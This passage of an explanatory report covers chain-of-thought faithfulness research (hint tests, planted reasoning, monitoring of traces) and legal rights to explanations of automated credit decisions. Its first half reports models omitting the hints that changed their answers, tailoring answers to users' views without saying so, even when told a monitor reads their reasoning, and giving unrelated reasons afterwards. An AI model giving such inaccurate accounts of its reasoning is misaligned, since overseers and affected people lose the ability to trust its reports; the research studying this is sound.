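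### Traces, summaries and later explanations

People can see a model's stated reasons in several forms. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its answer. Palod and colleagues note that users of the best-known products rarely see this trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also distinguishes the trace from how it is presented to users, since even a faithful trace can make errors hard to find. If a user asks "why?" after reading the answer, the model writes a new explanation.

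A model's reasoning trace is part of its input when it produces the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. A summary of the trace may leave out the one sentence that affected the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it.

Researchers often treat a model's reasoning trace as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

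### The hint test

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its reasoning trace, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Models followed cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, but their written reasoning left the cue out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

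Those results covered two models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and it rarely changed the answer. The other five changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases.

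Across those cases, 69.7% of traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%, but this doesn't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for counting an acknowledgment were broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime.

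### What counts as a mention?

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. For the main results, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained any telltale word, such as "professor". If it contained none, a panel of three language models decided.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
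|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the second method gave 82.6%, 12.9 points higher than the judge's figure. The gap was much wider for the professor hint (43 points) and for the model Qwen3.5-27B (about 31 points).

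Both methods may be accurate for what they measure. A trace could include a professor's preference for option C but present only chemistry as the reason for choosing it. In the lender's case, a trace containing "The officer suggests refusing, so let me check the record" would pass the word search even if the rest covered only missed payments.

The rankings change with the scoring method, although Young writes that they stay stable. From one method to another, the professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models to first. So a claim that one model's traces are more faithful than another's means little unless the scoring method is given.

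### In the trace but missing from the answer

A word search of the traces and the final answers separately found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had one of the widest gaps, with hint-related words in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the hinted option:

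| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| The trace only | 55.4% |
| The answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that the answers left out the hint because they were short, since the prompt told the models to select one option. Traces are also much longer than answers, so a word search is more likely to find a match in them. The word list for the earlier-conversation hint also included "consistent", which is common in ordinary reasoning.

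Either way, a reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in more than half of these cases, even though the trace contained a sign of it. A user of a commercial product would see that sign only if the summary of the trace kept it.

### Newer models

That dependence on summaries also makes the newest commercial models hard to test. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and several GPT and Gemini models, but their makers expose only summaries, so their scores can't be compared with scores for raw traces. In the post's tests, every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. Young cites an earlier study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones. Part of this gap may be harmless, because a model given a correct hint may also work out the answer for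 itself.

Researchers can read the raw reasoning traces of recent open-weight models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of these models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They gave each model a question with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue about what the user already believed. The cue was either a plain summary of the belief or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. It came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool the model appeared to have used.

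They also require more than a mention of the user's views. The trace has to record the decision to tailor the answer to those views, so it doesn't pass if the model only notes that the user is conservative and then argues the conservative side. On all 15 models, traces recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and that gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces on all 15 also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the cue.

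Some of this gap may be due to chance. With only two sides to choose from, an answer will sometimes happen to match the user's views, and then the trace would contain no decision to match them. Answers matched the cue somewhat less often when it came through a tool, so chance matches may make up a larger share of the tool cases. But this seems unlikely to produce a gap of 77 points.

Gema and colleagues found that telling the models a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it scored the tailored one higher 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the reasoning trace as well as the answer added at most about 2 percentage points. A lender's model that fetches the officer's note from a database, instead of finding it in the prompt,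 is in the harder of the two situations.

### Asking the model afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence near the start of the reasoning trace, written as if the model had produced it, that said to leave Einstein out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave the extreme reason that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans.

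Across 50 such questions, the sentences cut the share of lists containing the expected name from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. Traces can therefore shape answers.

Next, the researchers asked each model why it had left the name out. The table shows how often the reply gave the planted reason.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
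| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true rates may be a little higher, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every list, even when the list still contained the name. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the name in 44% of lists when the planted reason was plausible. But it can't account for the low rates for extreme reasons. A user who asks a chatbot to explain itself is relying on the kind of text that did worst in this test.

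Planting reasons in a model's trace is artificial, but traces can also go wrong without it. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times, so a sound comparison of X and Y can't have produced both answers.

### The case for reading traces anyway

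Some researchers think the hint tests set the wrong standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a trace only has to contain enough for developers to monitor the model, not everything behind a decision. METR's experiments suggest that traces might meet this standard. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad for intermediate results and doubts that we should read it as the model's account of itself.

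On this view, traces should be most informative when the model needs them to reach its answer. Picking the option a professor recommends takes no written working, so the model can leave the professor out of its trace and still give the same answer. But when a model multiplies two long numbers, an error in the written working will usually make the answer wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites both METR and Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

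Researchers also dispute what it proves when a trace leaves out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to traces that are incomplete but not false. A mention doesn't prove much about influence either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), whether a trace mentioned an authority's opinion was almost uncorrelated with a measure of that opinion's effect inside the model. The paper rightly treats the question as open because it had only 32 traces.

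METR's argument works well for developers, who can read thousands of traces and look for patterns, but it helps the refused applicant much less. If traces leave out the officer's note in three cases out of ten, a developer who reads a hundred of them will almost certainly learn of the notes from the rest. The applicant has at most one trace, and would be misled if it left out the note.

### Which steps mattered?

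Even when a trace omits nothing important, it can be hard to tell which steps affected the answer. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important, but the first didn't change the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

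They measured this by restarting the model many times from just before a step and just after it, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of step $a$ after the text $s$ is the difference between the two chances:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance before the step and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after it, so the useful check scores 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

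Steps that changed the chance of a right answer by more than 0.1 were fairly rare, and even rarer on easy problems, which fits METR's view. With reasoning mode on, the smallest model tested was more likely than not to get the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses. Much of what it wrote after that step made little difference to the outcome.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The better ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible, and even a model trained for the task did poorly on responses that ended in a correct answer. The experiments used small models and mostly maths problems, and did not test people. People might do better, but they would have only the same misleading text to work from.

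### What readers notice

A long trace is also tiring to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said the traces were too long, repetitive and badly structured, and relied instead on web searches or what they already knew.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured which faults readers find in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a description of a moral situation, with a model's judgment and an explanation of its reasoning. The researchers had put one of three kinds of fault into most of the explanations, and people said whether the one they saw contained an error.

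| The reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Had no planted error | 15.5% |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |

Omissions, which are what the hint tests find, were the hardest to spot. Park and colleagues' readers could use the picture and the description to work out what was missing, but an applicant who has never seen the officer's note has nothing to work from.

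Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that people would report an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording, yet their trust in the system stayed the same. Asking users how much they trust a confident model would therefore not reveal that they had become less likely to report its errors.

### Do traces persuade people of wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues say they do. An earlier section reported that traces made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, but the paper's claim can also be checked against its other figures. The participants were high school graduates who judged answers to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for them to solve alone, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

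The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and 41.9% for people who saw the trace. By this measure, traces reduced false trust, although the paper says they increased it. With 25 people in each group, the reduction is uncertain.

The results for summaries may matter more, since they are what most users see. Summaries had little effect on accuracy. People who read one were 56.2% accurate, about 2 points better than people who saw only the answer and 4 points worse than people who saw the full trace.

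The experiment gives stronger support to another worry, that a text can make people feel they see how an AI worked even when it played no part in the answer. After each problem, people said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 56.5% of the time for the trace, which the model had written while working towards its answer. They said yes most often, 83.0% of the time, for the one-sided argument in favour of the answer, which a different model had written afterwards.

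### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary chatbot replies, which usually give an answer followed by supporting details. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Some replies included supporting details, some had links to sources, and some had both.

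| The reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more right and wrong answers, though the increase was larger for right ones. Sources alone worked better because people accepted more right answers and 10 percentage points fewer wrong ones. Even so, people with sources alone were correct only about 53% of the time, averaged over right and wrong answers, which is barely better than chance.

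The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. The researchers checked that the links were real and relevant, which isn't always true of links a chatbot supplies.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, against 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that if providers polish their chatbots' prose and remove contradictions without correcting the answers, readers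 could lose a sign that an answer is wrong.

### Should anyone call this explanation?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that models' stated reasons don't match why they answered. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model produces more text by the same process as before. It doesn't look up the training data, the weights or the internal activity that led to the first output, so the new text can't report on them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

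Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and listed in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check on the first answer, though it was only more output from the same source.

Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations written after the answer, and Hao and colleagues' results fit it well. It is weaker for reasoning traces, which were much less common when Sarkar wrote. A trace comes before the answer and can change it, so it is part of the process even if it doesn't describe all of it. Sarkar may also go too far in saying that a later explanation can't reflect the real reason at all. One model in Hao and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B, gave the planted reason 70.9% of the time when the reason was plausible. However,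 that reason was written in the trace, where the model could use it, so the result doesn't show that a model can report causes that aren't written down.

Sarkar would keep these texts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and the model can often explain that well without any knowledge of its own workings. The reader can test the formula. Similarly, a step-by-step solution to a maths problem is useful if the steps are valid, whether or not the model followed them.

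When a user asks a model to explain itself, Sarkar suggests a disclaimer that it can't, followed by arguments for and against its answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read such arguments, without the disclaimer, accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the arguments may not suit people who think they already know the solution. Among participants who said they did, those who read both sides judged 61.5% of answers correctly, against 80.0% for those who saw only the answer, though this group gave few responses.

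Even with arguments on both sides, the refused applicant would not learn about the officer's note. The arguments concern whether the refusal was right, but the applicant also wants to know what caused it. The lender could find out by running the application again without the note. This is the hint test in reverse, and it doesn't require the model to explain anything.

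## What explanation does the law entitle people to?

In the European Union, if an automated system refuses someone credit, they can ask how it actually used their data. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. People don't usually have a right to the formula in either place.

The EU right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it was a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding introductory notes. A case that began with a €10-a-month phone contract settled the question.

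### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, describes the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

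Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had reached the score. The decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had done enough, so CK sued again.

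A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts get the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert said the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

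The court had good reason to want a check, since the information CK had received indicated that her credit was very good, while the actual assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right would be useless if companies could send people false explanations without anyone being able to tell. It asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

### What the CJEU decided

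Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that this is "a genuine right to an explanation". A person can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their data the system used.

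The judges reached this result partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch version and relevance in the Romanian one, while the English and German words can refer to how understandable the information is or how valuable. The CJEU decided that these meanings add to each other. It also relied on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do this properly without knowing the reasons. (The next section covers whether explanations are enough for this in practice.)

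The CJEU suggested that a company could meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and understandable. A company also can't refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated.

The invented lender could therefore tell its refused applicant that an income of €46,000 would have been enough. That sentence alone might not satisfy the law, because it doesn't show that missed payments also counted. The letter in the earlier table probably would, because it gives the income, the two missed payments and what would have happened without them.

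The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, though the court didn't say how to measure it. A lender that uses a language model and copies the model's stated reasons into its letters is taking a risk, since those reasons may omit what determined the answer. The ruling offers less protection against explanations that are accurate but chosen to suit the lender. The lender's two sets of SHAP values, one attributing the decision to missed payments and the other to income, both describe the rule it actually applied.

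### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

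This is a sensible compromise, because somebody independent can see the formula without the company's competitors seeing it. But it doesn't let CK check the explanation herself. She can check the facts about her, since the GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their own data. The invented lender's applicant could find a wrongly recorded missed payment this way, but may have to rely on an official with the time and skill to confirm that each missed payment deducts 8 points.

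The legal process is also slow. The CJEU doesn't decide the dispute itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the case went back to Vienna. By then the decision in CK's favour was more than five years old, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Who made the decision?

The right in Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions that a system makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. This limit could have left CK without an explanation from either company. Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it only supplied a score, and the phone company could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

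The CJEU had closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the leading German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which then refused to reveal how it weighted the facts. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The agency must then give the applicant an explanation.

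That test still leaves hard cases. Of the two loan officers in an earlier section, the one with four minutes per case almost certainly draws strongly on the score, while the one with half an hour may not. If the second officer doesn't, the applicant whose case gets more human attention has a weaker right to learn how the score worked.

### Two newer European rights

For consumer loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive removes this oddity. Article 18(8) applies from 20 November 2026 through each country's own laws. It lets consumers ask for an explanation whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data, regardless of how much a loan officer contributed. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

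In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) welcomes the lower threshold but finds the content of the right far from clear. The lender must explain the "logic" of the processing and its "significance and effects", which could mean anything from a note that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. The GDPR uses similar words, so courts will probably look to the CK ruling for guidance.

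Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring, education and credit. The organisation that used the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must explain the decision. The Act also requires the companies that build such systems to write technical documentation and instructions for use, but Article 86 gives applicants no right to see them.

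| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the system used | A consumer who applied for credit | Anyone affected by the decision |
| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that used the system |
| What triggers the right | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Any automated processing of personal data in the credit check | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
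| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | A clear explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. That must be right for most consumer loans, but Article 86 could still help someone whom the other laws miss. For example, a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van isn't a consumer under the directive, and may have no right under the GDPR either if a loan officer makes the decision and gives the score only some weight.

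### Did the 2026 delay include Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act. The main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

Article 86's start date, originally also 2 August 2026, doesn't seem to have moved with them. The article is in a different part of the Act, among the remedies. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is meant to record every change and lists none to Article 86.

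People may not be able to rely on this right yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for such systems apply. An employer might also lack the information to give a good explanation, because the company that built the system doesn't yet have to supply the instructions that the Act will require. A rejected job applicant could ask for an explanation now, but might have to wait for a court to decide whether the employer must answer. The delay matters less to people refused consumer loans, who can use the Consumer Credit Directive.

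### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which sets out the details. It applies whether a person or software refuses the credit, so an applicant doesn't have to show that an algorithm was involved.

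A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant they have 60 days to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must be the main ones, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the wording and purpose of the rules require them to reflect the real basis of the decision.

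The official commentary on Regulation B also addresses whom to compare the applicant with, which the CK ruling leaves open. Under the commentary, a lender that refuses credit based on a credit score can choose the main reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give much the same results.

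Missed payments rank first for the invented lender's applicant under both comparisons worked out in the first section. The comparison with people who apply for larger loans, which ranked income first, would be hard to defend under this commentary.

When a model has only two factors, the notice could list both. The choice matters more when a model has dozens, because the commentary says more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A factor ranked fifth may then be left out, and methods that rank factors differently will produce different notices.

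The lender also doesn't have to say in the notice how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the decision. It can write "length of residence" instead of "you have not lived there long enough". An American applicant who reads "missed payments" and "income" knows what to check for errors, but not that an income of €46,000 would have been enough.

### Guidance withdrawn, duty unchanged

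The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on applying these rules to complex models. In 2022, it told lenders that they couldn't excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying their model was too complicated to understand. In 2023, it warned them not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how they spent their money would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

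In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The law, the regulation and its commentary stayed in force, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, however complicated their models are. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply the rules. Careful lenders have little reason to change their letters, though less careful ones may expect the bureau to look less closely.

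### Colorado's new law

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will cover more than credit decisions. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), it applies to systems that "make, guide, or assist" important decisions about people, including those on loans. It replaces a 2024 AI law that had not yet taken effect and would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by their systems. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes the new law as mainly about notice and disclosure.

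If such a system contributes to a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The organisation must also give them a simple way to ask for more information about the system and the data it used. They can have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that the state's attorney general enforces the law and, by the day the law takes effect, must adopt rules on what these notices have to contain.

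Those rules could make a large difference for job applicants. "We used software to rank applications, and a manager reviewed the results" describes a system's role but doesn't tell a rejected applicant why they ranked low. Regulation B already requires lenders to give the main reasons for denying a loan, but it doesn't apply to jobs, so much of what applicants learn will depend on how detailed a description the attorney general requires.

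### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks that rights to an explanation often achieve very little. A bank can send customers attribution scores or model weights, which few of them understand, and claim to have complied. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the bank formally meets the requirement but the customer is no better off. The paper cites studies, some of them Górski's own, in which lawyers were shown texts where software had highlighted the words that mattered most to a model. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and didn't know how to interpret the highlighting.

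Górski's remedy is to require a justification, drawing on a philosophical distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the ruling, but doesn't have to report what happened in their brain or mind along the way. A judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks that a bank, similarly, shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score.

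In the loan case, the explanation is that two missed payments took off 16 points. A justification would add why the lender counts missed payments, presumably because they suggest that someone has trouble paying. When a payment failed because of the bank's own outage, as in the earlier case, the explanation is still correct because the model did count that payment, but the justification no longer holds because the outage isn't evidence of whether the applicant can pay.

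A justification would also help people use another part of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate financial information. If a model lowers an applicant's score because of their friends on social media, the applicant needs to know this and then needs the lender to justify it.

But a justification can be good yet unrelated to how the decision was made. Górski accepts that a judge's bias or intuition may affect a ruling without appearing in the written reasons. If a lender's model rejected someone because of their postcode, staff could probably still find a respectable reason in the file, such as a missed payment, and the applicant would get a persuasive letter that didn't mention the postcode. Górski is working on having language models write the justifications, supported by a layer of expert rules. Given the evidence in the previous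 section, that could make this problem worse.

So a justification can supplement a faithful explanation, but it is dangerous as a replacement for one. Górski's broad reading of the right includes both, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The CJEU has also ruled that a bank can't comply by sending a formula, which is the worst practice Górski describes.

### What the available methods can supply

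Even a lender that wants to comply may struggle to find a suitable tool. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), a team of engineers and lawyers, examined what European law requires of explanations in areas including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They found that the requirements differ by area and that existing methods don't fully meet them in any area, above all because the methods may misdescribe the model and don't show how certain their results are.

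*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten common methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act might demand. SHAP scored 5 both for naming only the inputs that mattered and for missing none of them, while LIME scored 2 on each. A popular tool for generating counterfactuals scored 1 for stability, because it starts its search from a random point and can give different answers to similar people. This instability matters because the CJEU suggested counterfactuals. A lender that uses such a tool would need to keep its settings constant and record them.

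These scores are judgments based on earlier papers, not new measurements. Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the first version, then changed every score. The high scores for SHAP are also questionable, because there is evidence that its results depend on whom the provider compares a person with. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't prove that any method complies with the law.

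In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed lawyers tool-generated explanations of a credit decision and asked them to assess the explanations under the GDPR. The lawyers found them hard to understand and short of information. If people who know the law can't use these explanations, most applicants probably can't either.

### The case for the rights as they stand

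Vague wording has an advantage, because a court can apply the words "procedure and principles actually applied" to a points score, a forest of decision trees or a language model. If the GDPR had named a particular method when it was drafted, lenders might still be using that method now, whatever its faults.

A company also takes a risk when it sends a false explanation to someone with a legal right to a true one. CK could demand information and go to court over it, which is how she discovered that her good score didn't match the refusal. The CJEU ruled that if the score and the refusal didn't match, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had reached the real result. If the company had only had to justify the refusal, it could have done so without mentioning the good score.

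The duty can affect a lender's choice of model before anyone applies for a loan, because a lender that must give accurate reasons for every refusal has a motive to avoid models whose decisions it can't explain. Górski reports that banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, though mostly for the benefit of their own staff. Górski also observes that organisations have much less motivation to make their systems explainable when no law requires it, which is a good argument for keeping even an imperfect right.

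People have to ask for an explanation under the European rights, a weakness that better wording wouldn't fix. Someone who doesn't know a score was involved, or who tries another lender instead of asking, never gets an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). American lenders have to contact every applicant they refuse, and many put the reasons in the first letter. The EU could require the same, and a lender that can explain a refusal on request could usually do so automatically.

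## Can an explanation help someone overturn a wrong decision?

An explanation can help someone overturn a wrong decision if it gives them something specific to check or add, such as a missed payment wrongly recorded against them. Most explanation methods don't do this well. They describe how the model behaves on similar cases, or what would lead to a better decision next time, and neither proves that the decision was a mistake.

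### Accepting a refusal or fighting it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes that people often run together. The invented lender refused an applicant with an income of €36,000 and two missed payments, who scored 20 against a pass mark of 30. For each purpose, the applicant might hear a different sentence:

| Purpose | What the applicant might hear |
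|---|---|
| Justification of the system | "Of the borrowers our scoring rule approved last year, 3% have fallen behind." |
| Recourse | "With the same payment record, an income of €46,000 would be enough." |
| Contestability | "Our records show missed payments in March and April, and if they are wrong, we will score you again." |

Justification in this sense is about whether the lender should use the rule at all, whereas Górski's justification, in the previous section, was about a single decision. Experts have to show that the system is reliable and fair, and the applicant mostly has to trust them. With recourse, the applicant treats the refusal as correct and prepares for the next application. Contestability is for an applicant who believes this refusal is wrong, and the applicant, rather than an expert, has to find the error.

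The lender also has less reason to help someone contest a decision than to advise them on how to get approved later. It gains a customer if they follow its advice and become a safer borrower, but admitting a mistake could damage its reputation or lead to a claim against it.

A counterfactual offered as recourse gives a target but not a way to reach it, and the steps towards it may change other facts that the model uses. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards would make the provider responsible for stating when its advice holds. But even perfect advice is the wrong remedy for a mistaken refusal, because someone who never missed those payments shouldn't have to earn €10,000 more to make up for them.

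### Speaking up for oneself

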